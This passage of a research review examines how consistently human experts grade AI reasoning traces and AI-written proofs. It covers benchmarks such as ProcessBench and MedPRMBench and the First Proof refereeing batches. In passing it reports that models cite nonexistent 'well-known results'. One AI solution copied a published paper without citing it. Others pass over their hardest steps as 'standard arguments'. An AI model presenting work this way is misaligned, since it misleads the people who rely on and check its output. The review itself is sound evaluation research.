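Answers were also easy to agree on because the researchers had removed many of the questions with disputable answers. They dropped 11 questions during labelling, some because the physics was ill-defined and others because more than one answer was defensible. One question about metal fatigue, for example, depended on a maximum number of load cycles, for which engineers use both one million and ten million. The researchers examined 99 questions closely and judged the reference answer wrong or physically impossible in 16 of them. The near-perfect agreement on answers therefore applies to questions that experts had already vetted.

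### Mathematicians grading submitted proofs

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison in mathematics, though its graders read finished solutions rather than reasoning traces. It contains 77 research-level problems from mathematicians, who also graded the models' answers to their own problems. The models could search the web and run mathematical software, but the graders did not see that work. They scored each answer's overall progress from 0 (none) to 3 (a complete solution) and judged eight yes-or-no features, with the option of saying they were not sure.

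To test the grades, several people independently graded answers to 43 of the questions, which produced 144 pairs of judgements.

| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the end result was correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the model understood the problem | 81.5% |
| Whether the answer was useful | 75.9% |
| Whether it relied on invented facts or results | 74.4% |
| Whether it misunderstood a concept | 74.0% |
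| Whether it contained a wrong calculation | 70.4% |
| Whether it showed insight | 68.9% |
| Whether its logic was wrong | 66.7% |

The graders agreed most on the end result and least on whether the logic was wrong, which is arguably the most important thing to know about a proof. The lower figures may overstate how well the graders agreed, because some agreement would occur by chance. In the main results, the problems' authors found each type of error other than faulty logic in well under 20% of answers. If two graders each flagged 20% of answers at random, they would agree on 68%, so 74% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.19. The doubly graded answers may have contained more errors than that, in which case kappa would be higher, but Schmitt and colleagues give only the raw percentages.

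For overall progress, graded on a four-point scale, two graders gave the same score in 56.2% of cases and came within one point of each other in 89.6%. The main text of *IMProofBench* uses the more lenient figure, describing agreement on this score as about 90%. Two graders picking scores at random, with all four equally likely, would come within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. In about one pair in ten, the scores were at least two points apart, as when one grader sees minor progress and another a complete solution.

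Schmitt and colleagues examined the discrepancies and found that a second grader sometimes marked a sound solution as wrong because they did not know that a result the model cited was real and applied to the problem. The mistake is understandable because models often introduce a crucial step as a "well-known result", and some of the results they cite do not exist. A grader from outside the specialism has to check the literature or guess. The researchers expect fewer such mistakes from the problems' authors, who know their own areas better. That is plausible, but most problems have only one author, so the data cannot be used to measure how well two equally expert graders would agree.

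Graders agreed on calculation errors only 70.4% of the time, although whether a calculation is wrong ought to be a matter of fact. Unfamiliar theorems don't explain this either. One possible reason is that graders put the same error in different categories. The grading website gave each grader a private space to record their own conventions, with the sample note "Matrix errors count as Calculation, Theory errors as Logic". Such notes would help one grader stay consistent across several answers, but another could consistently follow the opposite convention.

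### Naming the type of error or reasoning

Graders who agree that an answer is wrong may still disagree about what kind of failure it was. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers and an automated inspector judged transcripts of models' work. They agreed on whether the answer was correct for 97.8% of 178 items (kappa 0.932). For 142 items, they also judged whether the failure was of the type the study was investigating. They agreed on only 50.7% of these (kappa 0.093), compared with the 45.7% expected by chance.

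Raw agreement was close to 50% and Gwet's AC1 was only 0.015, so the kappa paradox does not explain this result. But the raters' instructions, which shared a core definition of the failure, differed in wording, format and examples. The human raters also read transcripts cut off at about 4,000 characters, so they sometimes did not see the final answer. These differences may have caused some of the disagreement about failures, though they barely affected agreement on answers.

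Experts can disagree about categories even when there is no error to classify. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a model to help solve a kind of logic puzzle in which a computer looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. The model chooses a variable on which to split the formula and explains its choice in one to three sentences. Two experts read 50 of these explanations and named the main rule of thumb in each, such as choosing the variable that appears most often. Their kappa was 0.37. One expert named that rule as the main one in 16 explanations, and the other did so in 21. The explanations were far too short for either expert to have lost track of the reasoning, and the researchers attribute the disagreement to explanations that used several rules at once.

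In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), two annotators classified the style of reasoning in 34 responses from each of two related models, one trained to reason at length and one not. They labelled each response as formal logic, everyday interpretation, a mixture of the two, or undetermined. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other. They mostly disagreed about whether a response was formal or mixed.

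One response shows how annotators can disagree about a model's reasoning. The model had to say whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". The inference is valid in standard formal logic, but most people would reject it. The model argued that burning plastic is harmful and that nothing in the first sentence supports it. It mentioned the logical rule only after that, and set it aside. One annotator called this everyday reasoning and the other called it mixed. They apparently differed over whether the logical rule was prominent enough to count.

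The annotators had also noted whether each response contained explicit logical language, everyday cues or expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers built new labels mechanically from these notes, kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. They conclude that annotators could identify the signals in the reasoning model's traces and disagreed mainly about how to combine them, while the other model's writing was itself ambiguous. With 34 responses per model, the difference in kappa is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion about the models. But the rise for the reasoning model suggests that a single label can hide agreement about the details.

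*MR-Align* (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Two annotators gave each of 775 reasoning steps one or two labels for its function. Their labels were identical for about 51% of the steps, and for about 83%, all of one annotator's labels were included in the other's. The second measure is easier to meet by chance, but many of the apparent disagreements were clearly cases where one annotator had recorded an extra function. Annotators in these three projects did not judge whether the reasoning was right, so weak agreement about its type does not mean that experts would disagree about its soundness.

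### How large the gap is

Raw agreement percentages can overstate or understate the gap between answers and reasoning because the questions offer different numbers of options. *Beg to Differ* (2025) examined whether models' reasoning in several languages supports their conclusions. Annotators agreed 80% of the time on the choice of answer, 79% on whether the reasoning contained enough information, and 69.7% on whether it was logically coherent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70, 0.53 and 0.39 respectively, so the raw percentages understate the gap in this study. These figures imply that chance would have produced agreement of about 33% on answers and 55% on information, which suggests that annotators had more options when choosing an answer than when judging information.

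The bias is in the opposite direction when graders locate an error. A solution with many steps offers many options, so two graders will match less often than on a yes-or-no question, even if they are equally skilled at both. The chance-corrected 0.43 from the physics study is therefore fairer to compare with the other figures than the raw 51.4%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain in both studies because *Beg to Differ* had only 72 annotated responses and the physics pilot had only 18 solutions.

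Some studies have found very little disagreement about reasoning, usually because they gave graders an easier task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Two annotators sorted 500 of the continuations by whether the final answer was wrong and, if it was not, whether the model had detected the error. They disagreed on 13, and 12 of those disagreements were about whether the model had detected the error. Neither annotator had marked the final answer wrong in any of the 13. The researchers knew where the error was, so the annotators did not have to search for it, which the physics graders found the hardest part.

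Graders have more trouble with missing steps, when they must decide how much a solution may leave out. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) also uses separate grades for the answer and the reasoning, and overall agreement was high. Most of the disputes concerned borderline traces, where a model set the problem up correctly but skipped a key derivation, took an unsupported shortcut, or only partly justified a right answer.

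Specialists can also give fairly consistent scores to reasoning when the criteria are narrow. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 traces in which models planned experiments to identify a reaction's mechanism. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.727 for how directly the proposed experiment tested the model's hypotheses and 0.651 for how specific the predictions were. They did not grade the final answers, so their agreement on reasoning can't be compared with their agreement on answers. A rank correlation also doesn't detect whether one grader was consistently stricter than the other, and the two were colleagues from the same laboratory, which may have made their scores more alike.

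The best evidence that the gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasoning can be small comes from Chu and colleagues, who had two annotators judge each of 2,598 responses to questions that required combining facts from supplied passages. The annotators disagreed about whether the answer was correct in 8 responses (0.3%) and about whether the reasoning was complete in 129 (5.0%). Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.726 for every yes-or-no judgement. For 910 steps that both annotators had marked unsound, they gave the same reason 82.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.754. That is far better than the agreement on failure types in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, although it leaves out steps that only one annotator had faulted. Chu's annotators could check every claim against a short set of passages and made their judgements in a fixed order as the researchers revealed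 information in stages, whereas the physicists and mathematicians had to rely on their own knowledge to decide whether a claim was true and whether it needed a proof.

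## Agreement records from step-by-step labelling projects

The experiments described so far are small because specialists' time is expensive. Projects that label reasoning steps for training or testing models are larger, often covering thousands of traces with several annotators on each, and their papers usually report how often the annotators agreed. But these projects aim to produce usable labels, so they settle, revise or drop many disputed ones. An agreement figure may describe the labels before or after these changes.

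### Unanimous votes in ProcessBench

*ProcessBench*, released in December 2024 and still widely used to test process reward models, has one of the fullest agreement records. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve openly available models wrote the solutions. The annotators all had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial before they started.

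Three annotators labelled each solution, naming the first faulty step or marking the whole solution correct. If they did not all give the same label, the researchers added up to two more annotators, one at a time, until three agreed. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed.

Annotators checked solutions more slowly and less reliably when they were unsure how to solve the problem themselves. The researchers therefore gave them the reference answers and solutions, but still told them to verify every step. Even with this help, the first three votes were often split.

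| Source of the problems | Faulty solutions: first three agreed | Faulty solutions: needed five annotators | Correct solutions: first three agreed | Correct solutions: needed five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Annotators agreed less on faulty solutions partly because they had to pick one step out of several. The GSM8K row suggests that they disagreed mainly about where the error was. Of its 207 faulty solutions, 200 ended in a wrong answer, and the annotators could see the right answer, so they can rarely have doubted that there was an error. Yet in a third of cases, the first three annotators did not all name the same step.

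The answer key helped annotators less on hard problems. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 51.8% contained an error in Omni-MATH, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K. Annotators working on Omni-MATH therefore often had to work out whether there was an error as well as where it was. The decline in agreement down the table reflects both harder mathematics and a less informative answer key. Solution length probably explains little of the difference between the two hardest sources, since faulty solutions averaged 8.9 steps in OlympiadBench and 8.6 in Omni-MATH.

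For about one in five of the correct solutions from Omni-MATH, at least one of the first three annotators reported an error that the eventual majority did not accept.

### The effect of discarding disputed solutions

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they had annotated, nearly all because no label received three votes. The percentages in the table cover only the solutions they kept, so agreement looks higher than it was across everything they annotated.

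The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the 3,400 published solutions. If those solutions are 70% of the original pool, the pool held about 4,860, and the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of them. Most of the discarded solutions were probably faulty, because votes can scatter over many steps only when annotators think there is an error. If all of the discarded solutions were faulty, counting them would lower the share of faulty solutions with a unanimous first vote from 54% to about 33%.

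The same counts limit how often two annotators can have given the same label. When all three annotators agree, all three pairs match. When they split two to one, one pair matches, and when they give three different labels, none does. On the published solutions, pairs of first-round annotators must have matched between 72% and 77% of the time. With the discarded solutions included, the range is roughly 50% to 65%.

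Discarding disputed solutions makes sense for a test set, because a label without majority support is a poor standard for scoring a model. But a model's accuracy on the remaining solutions probably overstates how well it would do on an unfiltered set. Some of the published labels also had only narrow majorities. For about a quarter of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, three annotators chose the published label and two chose something else.

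The researchers also discarded the cases, under 1%, in which the annotators had agreed on "no error" although the final answer was wrong. Most came from the Olympiad-level problems. Unless the answer key was wrong, three specialists had all missed the same mistake.

A lower discard rate does not necessarily mean that annotators agreed more. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied first-error labelling to science and logic questions and discarded about 15% of traces. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees labelled each trace, and those labelling science traces had studied the relevant subject. When the three disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could accept them or argue back. If they still differed after a second round, a two-to-one split was enough to keep the trace, whereas ProcessBench would have required another matching vote. Annotators could also skip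 traces they did not feel qualified to judge.

All three annotators agreed on between 72.0% and 92.1% of the traces that remained, depending on the subject. Sun and colleagues credit the discussion rounds for the high rate of full agreement, so these figures seem to describe the labels after revision. They give an overall rate of 76.4%, although their nine subject figures average about 81%. Either way, one annotator still disagreed on roughly a fifth of the traces after two rounds of discussion. The final label would be the same whether an annotator changed it after noticing a mistake or simply deferred to the other two.

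Chu and colleagues removed items earlier, before anyone labelled a response, which distorts the agreement figures less. Two screeners read 1,300 questions with their supporting passages and reference answers. They and an adjudicator excluded 434 questions, mostly because the wording was ambiguous or the passages lacked a necessary link, so the agreement figures apply only to well-posed questions. The screeners never saw the models' responses, so they could not exclude a question because its responses were hard to grade. Every response to the remaining questions stayed in the study, including the 823 (31.7%) that later needed adjudication, and the researchers calculated agreement before that adjudication.

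### Labels that begin as a machine's draft

Annotators can work faster by correcting a draft than by starting from nothing. They may also stay close to the draft, an effect known as anchoring. If they do, two annotators who see the same draft will agree more than they otherwise would.

Anchoring makes agreement in one large medical project hard to interpret, because the physicians checked labels that were already there. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals review reasoning about medical questions. Language models had inserted errors into sound reasoning, for example by removing a safety check or inventing a test result, and had labelled the steps they changed. On 1,000 of the altered traces, two physicians worked independently and gave the same label to 84.71% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.691 (95% confidence interval 0.669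 to 0.713). These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%. The physicians must therefore have marked roughly equal numbers of steps as sound and faulty, so rare errors did not lower the kappa.

The agreement between the two physicians is in doubt because both saw the same machine-proposed labels. When a physician accepted the proposal as accurate, the researchers recorded the machine's labels as that physician's own. Two physicians who accepted every proposal without reading it would therefore have agreed on every step, with a kappa of 1. Kappa corrects for how often graders use each label, but not for a shared starting point.

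Suppose, for illustration, that each physician independently accepted the machine's labels on 70% of the traces. Both would have accepted them on 49% of the traces, and so agreed on every step in them. To reach 84.7% agreement overall, they would have needed to agree on only about 70% of the steps in the other traces, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4.

The real effect could be smaller. Many of the proposed labels were presumably correct, since the models had inserted the errors, and a careful physician would accept a correct label. The physicians also raised many objections. Of the 14,982 altered traces in the full project, Zheng, Wang and colleagues dropped 1,600 because physicians had made corrections that at most one of three language models supported.

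That filter could also remove cases in which human expertise mattered most, because a physician may object for a good clinical reason that the models miss. The remaining labels are those that language models are relatively likely to agree with, which could inflate the score of any model tested on them.

The physicians' disagreement is easier to interpret than their agreement. They differed on about 15% of the steps even though they started from the same proposed labels, and they would probably have differed on more if each had started from an unlabelled trace.

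For the *DDx-TRACE* (2026) collection, GPT-5.2 drafted a structured file for each of 211 brain-imaging cases, covering the patient's history, the scans and the scoring criteria. Physicians had to correct 137 of these drafts, which suggests that experts don't simply approve whatever they are shown. However, this count doesn't include the errors they missed.

### Narrow and broad questions

The physicians in *DDx-TRACE* agreed less than those in *MedPRMBench*, but they judged the steps of a diagnostic work-up in a published case rather than a model's reasoning trace. At least two of five board-certified physicians labelled each case, marking each scan as essential, optional or unnecessary. They gave the same label in 75.2% of 814 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.360, and they disagreed mostly about whether a scan was essential or optional.

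The figures imply that the physicians would have agreed about 61% of the time by chance, so they must have used one of the three labels much more than the others. This imbalance partly explains the low kappa. If both physicians used the labels in the same proportions, Gwet's AC1 would be about 0.69. Senior physicians still had to settle at least one dispute in 182 of the 211 cases, and the researchers left 20 cases out of their evaluation because contradictions remained after that review.

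Two doctors who read a scan the same way may still disagree about whether it is essential, because one wants to exclude a rare but dangerous disease before naming a common one, while the other considers the common diagnosis secure enough. The doctors agreed on the proper order of the scans in 74.1% of 1,492 comparisons, and most of the conflicts were swaps between neighbouring positions. Agreement was lowest on general impressions of the case, with a kappa of 0.267 for its difficulty and 0.187 for its rarity.

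Chu and colleagues asked a much narrower question, whether the supplied passages and earlier steps supported a given step. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.726 over 12,101 steps, close to the chance-corrected agreement in *MedPRMBench*. Raw agreement was much higher than in *MedPRMBench* (95.1% against 84.7%), but 90% of the steps were sound, so annotators would have agreed on about 82% by chance. When one annotator marked a step as unsound, the other did too about 75% of the time.

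Chu's annotators also had fewer clues. They worked in four passes, and the researchers revealed more information as they went:

| What the annotators judged | What they could see | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each step was sound | Question, passages and trace | 0.726 |
| Whether the trace pursued the right question | The same | 0.739 |
| Whether the trace established the model's answer | The model's answer as well | 0.797 |
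| Whether the trace's claims sufficed for the correct answer | The reference answer as well | 0.759 |
| Whether the model's answer was correct | The same | 0.990 |

Annotators who know that the answer is wrong will probably search the steps until something looks faulty, and those who know that it is right may read the steps too generously. Hiding the answers during the first two passes prevented both problems. The alpha of 0.726 is impressive because the annotators reached it without the help that ProcessBench gave its mathematicians, although their task of checking claims against supplied passages was also easier.

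Even so, small disagreements about steps add up over a trace. The responses in Chu's study averaged fewer than five steps that made any claim. Annotators disagreed about the soundness of only 4.9% of those steps, but 22.9% of the responses contained at least one such disagreement. At the same rate per step, a trace of fifty steps would very likely contain one.

The effect of a broader question is easiest to see when the same people grade the same cases. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on series of brain scans taken over time, with six set questions about each patient. Two neuroradiologists independently scored 60 answers about ten patients on a scale of 1 to 5. Their weighted kappa was 0.821 overall but varied by question.

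| Question about the patient | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Where the main abnormality was | 0.86 |
| What changed early on | 0.79 |
| How to characterise the change | 0.94 |
| How the extent of disease developed | 0.75 |
| What the latest scan showed | 0.65 |
| What the whole series meant | 0.31 |

Lan and colleagues attribute the low final figure to the greater ambiguity of combining all the evidence. This is plausible, since two specialists can agree on every finding and still weigh the findings differently. But each of the six figures rests on only ten answers. According to an automated judge, even the strongest models passed the final question no more than 7.1% of the time. If most of the answers were poor, the narrow range of scores may itself have lowered kappa. One reviewer also rescored the answers after the researchers had finalised the rubric, which may have raised agreement on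 all six questions.

A high coefficient can also hide disagreement about individual steps. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 graduate students grade the reasoning behind 600 pieces of code, with three students on each task. The students decided which steps were essential, which followed logically from earlier ones, and which of the task's requirements the reasoning covered. The researchers turned these judgements into scores for each trace, and the ICCs for those scores were 0.926 for efficiency, 0.934 for logic and 0.863 for completeness.

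Those ICCs are for the average of three students' scores. The Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of one student's score at about 0.81, 0.83 and 0.68. Each score also covers a whole trace, so two students could both find eight of ten steps essential but disagree about which two were not. The high figures from Xue and colleagues are good evidence that students can rank traces consistently, but weaker evidence that they would give the same label to a particular step.

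### Separating the causes

Difficulty is the best-supported cause of disagreement, because agreement in ProcessBench fell steadily from the easiest source to the hardest under a single set of rules. *LSR-Ben* offers some evidence that length matters less. Its traces on problems that mixed several forms of logic were the shortest on average, at 8.0 steps, but had the lowest rate of full agreement, at 72.0%. Its traces on deductive logic averaged 21.1 steps and had a full-agreement rate of 76.2%.

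Apart from the sixty answers in *BrainTRACE*, the evidence that narrow questions improve agreement comes mainly from comparing different projects. Chu's annotators and the *DDx-TRACE* physicians differed in their training, material and labels as well as in how broad their questions were. Still, checking a claim against a page is so different from deciding whether a scan was essential that this probably explains much of the gap in agreement.

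The effects of reference solutions and pre-filled labels are harder to estimate. A reference solution can help annotators see that a step is false, but it can also lead several of them to reject a valid method that differs from it, which would raise agreement while making the labels worse. A project could measure this by giving the reference solution to only half of its annotators. It could test whether annotators anchor on pre-filled labels by having some of them label the same traces from scratch, or by inserting a few wrong labels and counting how many the annotators correct.

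### What the records leave out

Labelling projects usually publish one label per item, because that is what a developer needs. The example record in the ProcessBench paper gives the solution, whether its final answer was right, and the number of the first faulty step, but not the mathematicians' votes. A label that won by three votes to none therefore looks the same as one that won by three to two. When a model disagrees with the label, someone testing it cannot tell from the record whether it made an obvious mistake or agreed with two of the five mathematicians.

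The reasons for the votes are often missing too. Zheng and colleagues did not ask their annotators to name the type of error because they considered the categories too hard to apply, so readers cannot tell from the labels whether a disagreement was a slip or a dispute over what counts as an error. Sun and colleagues collected reasons, but used them to help the annotators reach agreement. When annotators label each trace only once, it is also unclear whether they would give the same label a month later, so readers cannot distinguish a lasting difference of opinion from a moment's inattention.

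Agreement can also depend on who the annotators are. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a urologist with more than 25 years of experience and a junior physician from the same clinical setting label *UroReason*, a set of 305 segments of model reasoning about children's urology cases. The two could agree because they shared local practices, or because the junior deferred to the senior. The researchers then merged "incorrect", "hedging" and "partially true" into one category of segments that should not be trusted without review. This is a cautious choice for patients, but the merged labels no longer show disagreements between "partially true" and "incorrect".

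Discarded and overruled labels are the most valuable part of a project's data for studying disagreement. *MedPRMBench* is unusually helpful because its public files include the physicians' first annotations, the later checks, the models' votes and the reasons for dropping items. A researcher could use these files to recalculate agreement for only the traces in which at least one physician changed the machine's labels.

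## Mathematicians refereeing proofs written by AI

Mathematicians who referee a finished proof read a polished argument, not a reasoning trace. Research on proofs written by people finds that mathematicians agree only partly in their judgments, even though their unusually strict idea of what a proof is should make them more likely to agree than other specialists.

Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted the argument usually still considered it valid after the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most of them seem to have applied a different standard rather than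 overlooked something.

An invented example shows how a short argument can divide careful readers. For any power k other than −1,

∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (k + 1)

A proof that the integral of 1/t from 1 to x is ln x might start from the formula ∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), which holds for k ≠ −1, and let k approach −1. Then tᵏ approaches 1/t and the right-hand side approaches ln x. The conclusion is true, but the proof assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which can fail for other families of functions. It holds here because the largest difference between tᵏ and 1/t on the interval shrinks to zero. One mathematician may consider this a detail any reader could supply, while another may consider it the only step that needed a proof.

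Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement. They showed 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. Ordinary proofs may then produce little dispute, as long as readers agree on what a proof can leave out.

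### From informal checks to formal refereeing

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. In February 2026 the organisers released a first batch of ten problems and gave anyone a week to attempt them. They did not grade the solutions, so verdicts came from informal discussion and from any checks the participants arranged.

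The experts who assessed one of Google's proofs did not all agree about it, and OpenAI said it was no longer confident in one of its own. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes the work as a fast sprint in which people sometimes picked the best of a few attempts. The participants did not follow a common procedure, so these cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of agreement.

The organisers graded the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems. The organisers recruited 30 specialists as referees, three for each problem, from names the problems' contributors had suggested. A technical fault prevented one system from producing a solution to one problem, leaving 39 solutions to grade. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 and did not know which system had written which solution.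 Two or three referees reported on each solution, giving the most weight to correctness, and the editors used their recommendations to reach a single decision on it.

The editors published a written summary of the reports on every submission. Counting through those summaries gives the following picture.

| Decision | Meaning | Submissions | Referees reported on the same side of the pass line | No individual grades in the summary |
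|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement concerns style | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the strategy | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| Total | | 39 | 26 | 13 |

A solution passed if the decision was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions". For 26 of the 39 submissions, the summaries show that all the referees who gave a recommendation agreed on whether the solution should pass. These include two whose proofs all three referees called correct and complete, which guaranteed a pass under the rules. The summaries describe no submission that one referee would have passed and another failed. For the other 13, they give the editors' decision but not each referee's grade, so the referees could have split on anywhere from 0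 to 13 of them.

It is probably near the bottom of that range. Six of the 13 solutions were rejected, and they had conspicuous faults. One cited a nonexistent theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove. Another stated two false inequalities on its first page, a third proved a weaker theorem than the one posed, and the other three were openly incomplete. The seven that passed all solved their problems, according to the editors, and the complaints about them mostly concerned missing credit and poor writing.

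Chance cannot explain this level of agreement. The editors passed 17 submissions and failed 22, so two referees giving random verdicts in those proportions would agree about 51% of the time. The kappa paradox does not apply, because passes and failures were almost equally common.

### Why the referees agreed

The First Proof referees seem to have agreed more than the *IMProofBench* graders did, partly because many submissions were easy to judge. Two of the rejected solutions were attempts to prove false statements, and several systems labeled their own solutions incomplete. Agreement that such work fails doesn't show that the referees would agree about a nearly complete proof.

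The referees also worked in the same building and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, though the editors told them to make their own judgements. For one solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence between objects, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, and looked together for ways to fill its main gap. This is a sensible way to review a difficult proof, but it meant their recommendations were not fully independent, because a referee who had missed the gap would have learned of it from a colleague.

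The grading rules also removed some likely disputes. Abouzaid and colleagues decided that a comprehensible, correct solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however badly it was written or referenced. One solution about Möbius bands followed a published paper line by line in places, down to its labels for points, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a paper by a human author for this. The solution passed under the First Proof rule, and the referees did not have to weigh plagiarism against correctness.

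Referees who gave the same grade sometimes had different reasons. Two of them asked for major revisions to a solution about von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators used in quantum theory. One considered the approach correct and estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it. The other pointed out a missing construction and several unjustified calculations. Referees can also agree that a solution passes but grade it differently, as when one found a solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions to its wording.

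Differences of this kind matter when researchers reuse the reports. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, turned them into a benchmark for automatic proof checkers. They excluded one of the four systems and kept only submissions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 proofs with 24 marked errors. Excluding one system would leave 29 or 30 submissions. If agreement was the only other condition, nearly half of those failed it, so the referees probably had to agree on more than whether a proof passed. Whatever the exact rule, it makes the benchmark easier, as discarding disputed solutions did for *ProcessBench*.

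### A new scale in October 2026

First Proof changed the grading for its third batch. Five systems attempted ten problems, and 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University in October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (whether a solution credits the work it relies on). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two or three referees scored each submission, that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that 0.5 or more counted as correct.

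The organisers introduced negative scores because they wanted systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one, and a system from Anthropic did leave some problems unanswered. Withholding weak attempts could make the referees' task harder, since fewer of the remaining solutions would be obvious failures. In this batch, though, the referees found major errors in everything submitted by one system, which used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. An agreement rate for the whole batch would therefore include many solutions that were easy to grade, and a rate for the strongest systems alone would be more informative.

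The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven (First Proof, 2026). These totals don't reflect the quality of citations or exposition, which were scored separately. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of the ten GPT-6 Astra solutions, and about a third of ProofCouncil's responses had a negative average score for exposition. Under the June scheme, a correct solution with poor citations and one with a small mathematical gap could both receive "minor revisions", and readers could tell them apart only from the referees' comments.

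An average score can hide disagreement between referees. A correctness score of 0 could mean that two referees were both undecided, or that one gave 1 and the other −1. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 from three referees average 0.33, so if the 0.5 threshold applies to the average, one firmly negative referee would keep a proof from counting as "solved" even though the other two were fully satisfied. Requiring near-consensus rather than a majority may be a good rule for proofs, since a single fatal error can invalidate one.

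### When a gap is minor

Every published proof leaves something out, and most of the serious arguments between First Proof referees were about omissions. Some referees asked the editors how to tell one grade from the next. For any solution with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field had repaired it. The revision was minor if the referee would be confident enough to accept the repair without checking it, and major otherwise.

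The test is clearer than the word "minor", but its result depends on the referee. A specialist who has filled similar gaps before may be sure that the repair will work, while a referee from a neighbouring field would want to see the repair. Two referees could therefore describe the same gap identically and still grade it differently.

Written policies can differ even more. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains one policy for olympiad solutions and another for research-level solutions from First Proof. Both distinguish minor faults from substantial ones, but they treat a missing argument very differently.

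| What the grader finds | Olympiad policy | First Proof policy |
|---|---|---|
| A routine detail is missing | Minor | Minor |
| A difficult lemma is stated without proof, but the proposed route to it is coherent | Substantial | Minor |
| The proof depends on a false claim | Substantial | Substantial |

Under the research policy, a gap counts as minor even when the missing lemma is "nontrivial, not readily fillable", unless the grader finds a specific reason why the approach fails. The grader needs such a reason to reject the solution, whereas an olympiad marker expects the writer to prove the lemma. Both rules are reasonable, since competitions reward complete solutions within a known syllabus and research mathematicians often exchange outlines that assume much shared knowledge.

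The First Proof referees seem to have been stricter than the policy written for their problems. One solution about von Neumann algebras gave no proof of its central technical result, only a citation with no indication of how to apply it. A referee agreed that the approach works but considered this "by no means obvious or routine", and all three referees asked for major revisions. A grader following the research policy might have called this gap minor, because the claim was stated and nobody had found a reason for it to fail. Similarly, the referees thought the fact missing from the matroid solution was probably true, but proving it would take substantial work, and the editors rejected the solution.

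AI-written proofs make these judgements harder because they omit different steps than human-written proofs do. Human authors normally skip the easy parts, so an omission suggests that the step is routine. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to treat routine matters in great detail and pass over the hardest steps, sometimes with a remark that they followed from "standard arguments". One solution justified a trivial piece of algebra in full. Another had pages on easy material but only one vague paragraph on its most crucial step. A referee who assumes that omitted steps are routine would be too generous to the steps that most need checking. *QEDBench* (2026) shows that some language models used as graders give university-level proofs higher marks than people do, which would make the problem worse.

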